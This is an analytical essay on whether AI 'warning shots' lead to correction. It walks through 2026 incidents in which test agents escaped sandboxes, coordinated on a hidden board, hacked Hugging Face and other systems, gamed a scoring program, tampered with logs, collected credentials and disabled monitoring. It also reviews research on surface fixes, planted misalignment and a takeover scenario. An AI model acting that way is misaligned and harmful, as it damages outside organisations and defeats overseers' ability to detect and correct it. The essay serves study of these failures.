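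Another reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them, which would explain the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying gases. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, since many governments had reasons to want them but few have them. A reader pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading and had the leverage to make smaller countries comply. A severe enough AI failure might give the United States and China a similar shared interest, though they would have to restrain themselves as well as other countries.

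Other replies questioned how hard anyone had tried. One reader asked which campaigns and policy papers the valiant effort had included. Another, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, thought influence was easy to get. Soares was judging the result after less than two years, and a third reader wrote that activists normally expect major legislation to take six to ten. That reader cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign behind the law that let Medicare negotiate drug prices.

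The history of gain-of-function research also looks less bleak over a longer period. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause at home until agencies had written a new policy. Neither step was close to the global ban Soares had in mind. But the 2014 accidents led to a pause within months even though they killed nobody, which is roughly what Garfinkel's argument predicts.

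Covid was also an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research, because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. People who believed it came from animals could draw lessons about wildlife markets instead. If investigators could trace an AI failure to one company's system, it would be harder for people to draw such different lessons.

Rohin Shah and the AI researcher Evan Hubinger had a different objection, which was that neither had been counting on governments. Hubinger hoped that a warning would change the behavior of leading companies that already took the risk seriously. Shah hoped it would lead to more safety research and make it easier to persuade companies to use particular safety techniques. Soares's evidence about Covid has little bearing on either hope.

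Two other readers put numbers on the chain of events, and their estimates differ enormously:

- **Thomas Larsen** gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance. If one occurred, he saw an 80% chance that people would move substantial resources into safety and a 70% chance that this would be enough, so a warning had a 56% chance of leading to success. He was thinking mainly of researchers in AI companies changing their minds.
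- **Eli Lifland** gave a warning shot a 75% chance. But he put only 50% on safety advocates having a good plan ready, 35% on their having the influence to carry it out, and 5% on the plan preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Those three come to less than 1%.

Lifland's and Larsen's estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Lifland considered only worlds that would be doomed without a warning, while Larsen's 56% includes worlds where people might have succeeded anyway. The rest of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether a warning would work by itself or only through the people who had prepared for it. Larsen called his 70% very uncertain, and another reader offered to bet against his 80%. Larsen's 10% looks too low now if the break-ins of 2026 count as warning shots.

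### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event, a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984. Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely in *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggests future harm. It affects a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. He writes "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

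*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, found that Covid met this definition poorly. It built up over weeks, spread worldwide, and was known to officials before the public. It still dominated news coverage and the work of Congress, which passed eleven laws about it between March and August 2020. These paid for tests, treatment and economic relief, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. The paper appeared before the pandemic ended, so it could not rule out later reforms. But its findings suggest that Covid was a poor test of how governments react to sudden, local failures, which most imagined AI warning shots would be.

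The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is an encouraging example. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska, pictures of oil-soaked animals in a wilderness spread across the country. A year later Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to oil spills. DeLeo and colleagues note that such successes are not typical. Most disasters draw attention without mobilizing enough people to change policy, and several events over time tend to matter more than a single one. A run of medium-sized AI incidents might therefore do more to change policy than one spectacular failure.

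In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, Birkland argues that a disaster sets off a burst of competing explanations, each attached to a solution that somebody already wanted. He criticizes his own earlier theory, which implied that a disaster clarifies what went wrong and so narrows the choice of remedies.

After the September 11 attacks, it was clear that the hijackers had carried weapons through lax airport checks and entered cockpits that did not lock. Congress addressed both problems, but first it passed the Patriot Act, which included many provisions that conservatives had wanted for years. The official inquiry did not publish its findings until 2004. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, bad parenting and underfunded schools. Congress passed harsher penalties and paid for school security, which were among the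 few responses within its power.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. The 1979 accident killed nobody and did no visible damage, so the industry could present it as proof that its layers of safety equipment worked. Because a warning shot is by definition a failure that people contained, an AI company could make the same claim about its own. The accident is also weaker evidence than it first appears that warnings restrain a technology. Carlsmith counts accidents among the reasons that nuclear power declined, but Birkland cites research showing that political support for it in the United States had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident.

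### What makes a warning useful

Carlsmith wants warnings to come early, when systems are easier to control and researchers have more time. But weak systems are easy to dismiss. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that an adequate warning would have to show that a system is both clearly misaligned and technically impressive, for example by subverting security measures in a way that makes sense only as an attempt to escape. It concedes that a system able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. The most convincing warnings are therefore likely to come late, and this conflict is most severe when the range of capability between a convincing warning and a catastrophe is narrow.

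Preparation helps people respond to smaller AI failures because it lets them act on weaker evidence. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, several warnings have already failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening. The essay says its author took ChatGPT as a warning because of years spent thinking about what such a system would imply. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding on a response before anyone knows whose system will fail. A company that has agreed in advance to halt training if an AI tries to escape has less room to explain away an attempt by its own system.

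When nobody can establish what caused an event, people can interpret it however they like, as they did with Covid. Establishing the cause of an AI incident requires keeping records of what each system did, reporting the incident quickly and letting outsiders check the account. If for the first month only the company knows what happened, it can settle on a reassuring story before anyone else has the facts.

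A good remedy also has to be ready before a failure happens, because other people will propose their own. One reader of Soares's post hoped that governments would find it easy to break up big technology companies or restrict China, because they already know how. Another replied that a breakup would intensify the race among developers, which makes caution harder. A frightened government might also conclude that it needed the system that alarmed it before its rivals got it.

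*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes preparing a remedy in advance, an "Off Switch" made up of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work at the same institute as Soares, expect catastrophe by default, so they favor an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. They don't think the political will for a halt exists yet, and they would build the Off Switch first. Governments would have to know where the specialized chips are, monitor their use and be able to enforce restrictions across borders. Companies and governments would also need emergency plans for limiting the immediate harm from an AI failure and learning the right lessons from it.

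Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the danger of misalignment should also want the Off Switch, because the same tools would help against terrorism and international instability. Skeptics may still worry about who would control it, and Barnett and Scher consider their own plan incomplete and difficult to carry out. Most of their agenda consists of unanswered questions, including how governments could detect secret computing.

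A company whose agent misbehaves can shut it down the same afternoon, but stopping similar agents at its competitors requires an authority that can order a shutdown. If no such authority exists, creating one takes up much of the time gained from the early warning.

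## How companies and governments reacted when AI agents broke into outside systems

Before 2026, people arguing about how society would respond to an AI failure had to rely on comparisons with oil spills, pandemics and nuclear accidents. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organizations' computers. These break-ins are close to the warning shots that Carlsmith and Garfinkel discussed, and they give some evidence on each of the four conditions for correction: detection, consensus, capacity and timeliness.

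### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym and running the models without some of the safeguards that protect its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online. Agents stuck on the hardest problems then looked for answers on other people's computers. By 11 July they were running their own programs on the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

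About 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and California's attorney general later estimated that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attacking agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their own network, and they began stopping the tests. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and was told that they no longer worked. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

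### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. The dates below come from its own account, except for the June alert, which Axios reported.

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet. | The leaders who handle the July outage don't learn of the board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. | On-call staff let the test continue. |
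| 4–5 July | The agents overload a software service until it fails. | Staff close some security gaps, rebuild the service and resume testing. |
| 8 July | The agents get back online and rebuild their message board. | Nobody reacts. |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials. | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests. |

Someone had seen the agents misbehave about six weeks before the attack, but the observation did not reach anyone who both understood it and could act on it. Rebuilding the service in July erased the message board, but only by accident. The June alert failed for a different reason. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which describes the lawsuit California later brought, OpenAI took the suspicious activity for part of the test, which had asked the agents to hack.

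OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a little too favorable, since OpenAI had been using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

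Other cases took longer to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. On 4 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public, and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Three weeks later it disclosed that its agents had also interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

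Models from companies other than OpenAI also broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests going back to April, and Meta later reported break-ins by its own models. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google model also got out of a test environment and into a real outside system. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that one company's failure prompted others to look for similar failures of their own.

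The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people search. Cross reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of records, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those cases public. A company that has reported two cases may be more careful than OpenAI, or it may not have looked for more.

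### Agreement about the failure and disagreement about its meaning

By late August few people disputed that something had gone badly wrong, but explanations differed. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and blamed its agents' training as well as its own security. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction. In his complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

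Birkland would have expected this burst of competing explanations, each of which implies a different remedy. If the cause was a leaky test environment, better isolation would fix it, but if the agents had learned to cheat and to collect access they shouldn't have, isolation would only hide the problem until they worked somewhere less secure.

The investigation, by three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, supports parts of both explanations. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym problem. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI said this was unnecessary because its version of the scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to get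 past.

Some agents also stopped working on their own problems to gather credentials and access that might help the group. Instrumental convergence predicts something like this, but OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for working around their restrictions, so the agents may have been repeating a habit rather than reasoning that they needed power. Other agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

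Bonta could sue OpenAI without settling whether its agents had dangerous aims, because he only has to show that the company ran dangerous tests without proper safeguards. Governments likewise signed the Montreal Protocol before all the scientific questions about ozone loss were settled.

People agreed much less about slowing AI down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for external evaluators inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. On 29 September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

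The agreement between Amodei and Altman was also narrower than it sounded. Anthropic committed only to the first of Amodei's three steps, letting outsiders watch, and OpenAI promised to match that. Outside observation helps with detection, but neither company promised to go more slowly.

### What the companies stopped

A company can stop its own agents quickly once it decides to. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools connected to the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that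 smaller training runs and tests continued.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A source told Reuters that about a quarter of the engineers who look after OpenAI's production systems moved to security work in August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026).

OpenAI also set a rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the officials' advance decision in the 19-month example, this rule shortens the response. If it had existed on 27 June and the alert had counted as serious enough, the on-call staff would have had to show that the alert was false to let the test continue.

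On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. They succeeded in several ways, reaching the live internet and finding means to communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

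OpenAI says this pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Bonta alleges that it lasted only five days, probably because he counts from the public announcement on 25 September.

The companies also held back some products and research. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In that case, the correction came before deployment. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both steps were voluntary. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

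### What governments could do

American officials mostly began by asking for documents. State attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, according to Forkast (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a coalition of 15 states. It also wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the model, which was an internal model under test. The mistake matters because rules about releasing models would not have prevented the attack.

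Alabama sent a subpoena in late August, and California followed with an investigative order on 30 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter about facts already public. On 16 November he sued the company under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, asking the court to stop its alleged conduct and award damages. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had shared information constructively. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026) reports that two days after the suit, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation into whether agents from OpenAI and other companies had entered banks' networks. She had not decided whether to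 bring charges.

The federal response was broader but weaker. On 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation of the major AI companies.

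Binding rules are taking longer. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, though lawmakers had agreed on it earlier. Those requirements would have had little to do with agents escaping from a company's own tests, even if they had taken effect on time.

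Officials also depend on outsiders to check what companies say, and OpenAI has decided how much those outsiders see. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at its offices, and OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June, and also the following week, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months.

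In November OpenAI opened a trial program that gives METR and three other organizations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Outsiders had much worse access in July, but the new access alone would not have let them find the wiki posts or the Medicare case.

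### Response times and the growth of AI's abilities

These delays matter more if AI is improving quickly. Researchers often measure progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI system can complete. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this time was doubling about every four months, and Anthropic gave a similar figure in June. The table starts on 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and assumes that pace throughout.

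| Response | Date | Days since 11 July 2026 | Task length compared with 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July 2026 | 5 | 1.03 times |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 20 July 2026 | 9 | 1.05 times |
| METR and Redwood publish their findings | 26 August 2026 | 46 | 1.3 times |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | 128 | 2.1 times |
| New York's law takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 174 | 2.7 times |
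| The first postponed EU duties apply | 2 December 2027 | 509 | 18 times |

The companies' first reactions look fast by this measure, while legal responses address systems that may be several doublings out of date. The last figure is the least reliable, because nobody knows whether the pace will hold that long, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours. Task length also doesn't directly measure skill at avoiding control. A lawsuit can still be useful after two doublings if it makes companies more careful with their next models.

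When an attack is in progress, the number of days it takes to respond matters more than the number of doublings. The agents took about three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's staff took eleven days to notice that anything was wrong. A 30-minute rule suits attacks that move this fast. No court or agency could have acted that quickly, so the public depended entirely on Hugging Face's defenders and OpenAI's staff.

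Repairs also have to keep working against newer models. OpenAI described its strengthened research environments on 18 August, and a research model got onto the internet 33 days later.

### Low-cost correction or partial repair

An optimist can read this history as successful correction with limited damage. The main victim lost about two weeks of its security team's time, and OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. OpenAI stopped the agents, paused some of its training, spent heavily on security and gave up a planned release, though no law required it to. Its competitors examined their own tests. The September escape was smaller than the July one, and the company contained it. All this happened within a few months, and the failures caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's premise 4.

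A pessimist could argue that OpenAI kept fixing one security flaw only for agents to find another. Staff rebuilt a service in July, and the agents were back online within days. A larger overhaul in August did not prevent the September escape, and the next round of testing revealed more ways out. On 21 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had disabled parts of an internal system for monitoring misbehavior (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). Employees had raised security concerns with executives and the board for years, according to Mediafax, but the company began spending heavily on security only after the attack.

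The order of the disclosures makes the pessimist's case look stronger than it is. The public heard about the wiki and the Medicare portal in September, but at least the Medicare break-in happened in June, before OpenAI had changed its practices. A careful search after a scandal will turn up a stream of old incidents, which makes the company look as if it is getting worse. A fairer test is how many incidents began after the August overhaul. The September escape clearly did, but it is uncertain from OpenAI's brief October announcement whether the tampering with its monitors did too.

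One escape in three months is too little evidence to settle the question. The period is short, and training was partly or wholly suspended for some of it. OpenAI also took weeks or months to discover earlier cases, so an incident from October could come to light in January. An optimist can reasonably say that OpenAI responds once it notices a problem, but there is much less evidence that its repairs last.

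### Agents that were not trying to resist

Even a better record would provide little evidence about the correction premise, which concerns systems that resist the people trying to stop them. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. They wrote their plans in reasoning that investigators could later read, and coordinated on a board that staff could find. The attack ended when staff stopped the tests. A system trying to stay in control would have reasons to hide its plans, copy itself elsewhere and wait for a better moment.

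The agents did show some behavior of this kind. They tried to tamper with logs, and those that got into OpenAI's own network obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. But OpenAI attributes these actions to the agents' efforts to complete hacking tests, and they could succeed without avoiding correction for long.

A forecaster can estimate roughly how much one contained incident should reassure her. Suppose she starts with Carlsmith's 60% chance that a dangerous AI system would be stopped before it disempowered humanity. People could contain agents like OpenAI's in either kind of world. She might give that a 98% chance in a world that could also stop a resisting system, and 90% in one that couldn't. After seeing one incident contained, her 60% rises only to

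(0.6 × 0.98) ÷ (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 62%.

Several contained incidents would shift her view further, but by less than the same number of independent incidents would, because they involved similar agents and the same few companies. She also hears only about incidents that somebody discovered.

Exercises in which agents deliberately try to escape are better evidence because the agents are at least working against the defenses. OpenAI ran one in September, with mixed results. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more capable or more patient system might find a harder one. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting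 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs by 22 October.

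## Fixes that remove the visible misbehavior but not its cause

A surface fix stops a visible misbehavior but leaves its cause in place. OpenAI could check its network repairs by sending agents to look for a way out, as it did in September. Checking whether an agent has lost the tendency to look for ways out is harder, because the agent may behave well only in the situations its trainers thought of. If developers often settle for surface fixes, people could respond to every warning promptly and in good faith and still not correct the problem.

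### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Developers usually correct a language model by training it further. They show it examples of good answers, or they score its own answers and adjust it to give high-scoring ones more often. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is penalized for lying. Its trainers can only penalize the lies they catch, so they may teach it to avoid lies that people would detect rather than to avoid lying altogether.

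Suppose a system tells 100 lies in a round of training and reviewers catch 60 of them. After more training it might stop lying altogether, or it might drop the kinds of lie that reviewers caught and keep telling the other 40. Reviewers would see no lies in either case and give both versions a perfect score, so more scoring by the same reviewers won't make the dishonest version honest. Carlsmith adds that the training may teach the system which lies people can detect.

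If reviewers checked dates and prices but couldn't check claims about medical research, the version that still tells 40 lies may have learned to be accurate only about dates and prices. It doesn't have to be plotting anything. Researchers have found a similar problem in some models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Penalizing such a model for writing down a plan to cheat can teach it to cheat without writing down the plan.

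An experiment Anthropic published in 2026 shows that the same behavioral training can produce different values. Researchers gave models material with different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained them all on the same examples of those preferences. The models then expressed different preferences and opinions in areas the examples had not covered, such as art, literature and transportation. Someone who asked only about the cheeses in the examples would probably not have noticed these differences.

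### When the warnings stop

After a surface fix, a company can truthfully report that the incident has not happened again. Reporters lose interest, legislators turn to other problems, and safety researchers find it harder to argue for more money. Carlsmith worries that a lack of incidents could lead people to think that they have solved the earlier problems, or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence rather than from the systems' aims. The second mistake is more dangerous, because it implies that more capable systems will be safer. Warnings may also become rarer for other reasons, but in this case they become rarer because of how people responded to earlier ones.

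People who ignore a warning may still change their minds when the failure happens again, but those who think they have fixed the problem have little reason to look further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction about using AI systems to do safety research. If the research finds no way to align the next system, its developers at least know they have failed, whereas a convincing but mistaken argument that the system is safe would lead them to go ahead with it. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AI researchers are not trying to sabotage anything.

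The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described how a whole society could fail in this way. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. In a later, more detailed story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and plan military defenses that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by their results.

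Early on, some AI systems fake good results. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, military drones let the enemy take a city when they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine. People respond sensibly to each failure. They penalize the systems for frauds that come to light later, audit the auditors and use satellites to check on the city.

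Each fix lets people check more, but the systems still aim to produce reports that look good. As the world becomes more complicated, machines also come to design and run most of the cameras, inspections and regulations. Eventually the systems seize the sensors, make them report good news permanently, and stop anyone who tries to interfere. The reports don't show the disaster that follows, because people would have prevented any disaster that was going to appear in them.

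Schubert's charge of sleepwalk bias doesn't apply to this story, because people in it respond to every alarm they can understand. The story's weak point is the claim that they eventually stop understanding. One reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano agreed that if AI systems could explain the danger in a way people understood, people would train some of them to do it. His story therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He considered this one of the more pessimistic parts of the story. He also said he expected people to have more time and make much more progress than they do in the story, so he was not offering it as a forecast.

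A less extreme version of this can happen without a takeover of the sensors. Suppose developers patch ten unrelated failures, and each patch has an 80% chance of removing the underlying cause. The public sees ten problems fixed, but on average two of the causes remain, and the chance that all ten are gone is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### How much good behavior proves

Suppose a developer retrains a system after an incident and is 50% confident that this removed the cause. The system then behaves well for six months. She thinks six months of good behavior would follow a true fix 95% of the time and a surface fix 80% of the time, because the situations that would expose a surface fix are uncommon. Her confidence should rise only to 54%. This is the same calculation that gave 53% for the company that caught its agents evading their monitors less often.

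If she instead finds a test that a surface fix would pass only 20% of the time, and the system passes it, her confidence rises to 83%. The six months are weak evidence because they would probably have gone well even with a surface fix.

| Evidence | Chance of good behavior after a true fix | Chance of good behavior after a surface fix | Her confidence if the system behaves well | Her confidence if it misbehaves |
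|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of ordinary use | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| A test that usually exposes surface fixes | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| The same test, if the system recognizes it as a test half the time | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| The same test, after training the system on it | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The third row assumes that a system with a surface fix recognizes the test in half of the cases and always behaves well when it does. In the other half, it passes a fifth of the time. The test looks as demanding as before but has lost most of its value. The last row shows what happens if the developer adds the test to the training material, a natural step when the system keeps failing it. She then learns almost nothing from a pass.

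More time doesn't necessarily help. Nine separate six-month periods of good behavior would provide about as much evidence as one pass on the 20% test, but only if the fault had a new chance to appear in each period. If the system keeps doing the same work for the same customers, a situation that didn't arise in the first six months probably won't arise in the next six either. The result also depends on her initial confidence. A developer who started at only 20% would reach 23% after six quiet months and 54% after the better test.

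### Faults that returned

To learn how well surface fixes pass ordinary tests, researchers can plant a fault in a model, treat it, and then look for the fault in unusual places. Earlier experiments had shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested remedies that seemed to prevent this. They asked the treated models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then similar questions that included some feature of the bad training material.

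| Bad training material | Remedy | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the bad material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes | Mix them with four times as many harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
| Insecure code | Mix it with four times as much helpful conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code | Train afterward on 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.4% |
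| Insecure code | Reword the requests so that a teacher seems to want flawed code for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The first three rows are for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. In the two middle rows, the researchers triggered the misbehavior by telling the model to format its answer like code. A developer who relied on the ordinary questions would have thought all four remedies worked.

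The remedies did reduce misbehavior. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.4% of answers were bad even with the code formatting, though that would still be about 4,000 in a million. Results varied between models. With the requests reworded, about 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the classroom wording, compared with 7.1% of GPT-4.1's.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look requested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without such an instruction gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as those answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But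 when the same instruction came before a question, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters led them to answer as Hitler a substantial share of the time.

These faults were artificial, but a related one has appeared in more realistic training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that one of their models, which had become misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks, was still misaligned in some contexts after ordinary safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the wider misbehavior, and Anthropic has used this method on its own products. Dubiński and colleagues imitated one feature of that training by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's. This reduced misaligned answers under the original instruction from 21.6% to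 11.6%, but did not eliminate them.

A fix also has to last, because companies keep training their models after they repair them. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. After this training, the hint made one model get 70% of the questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly, up from 26%. Showing it examples of honest answers cut the figure to about 6%. But this kind of fix was often shallow, and further training could easily bring the cheating back.

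A method that starts the model partway through a misaligned answer and rewards it for recovering had more lasting success. It cut the cheating to 2%, and in most comparisons the fault came back least after more training. The exception was a smaller model with the cheating fault, for which examples of honest answers held up better when the model was heavily retrained to cheat.

One method He and colleagues tested was to directly reduce the model's tendency to produce cheating answers. On the smaller model, this led to the least cheating of any method, with only 0.6% of answers switching to the hinted option, but the model also got fewer than 1% of the hinted questions right. It had stopped following the hints without going back to solving the problems, and a developer who measured only cheating would have considered the method a success.

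Findings like these have encouraged the idea that safety training changes only how a model presents itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that studies of some models fit a weaker claim, that training can change refusals more easily than broader knowledge and reasoning. It warns that these studies don't show that safety is just a filter added on top.

### Fixes that carried over

An optimist can reply that planted faults make fixes look less effective than they are, and that many fixes do work beyond the cases used in training. The best evidence on both sides comes from one company that treated the same fault in different ways.

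Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests when this served their goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop its Claude models from doing so. It first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much material brought it down to about 1%.

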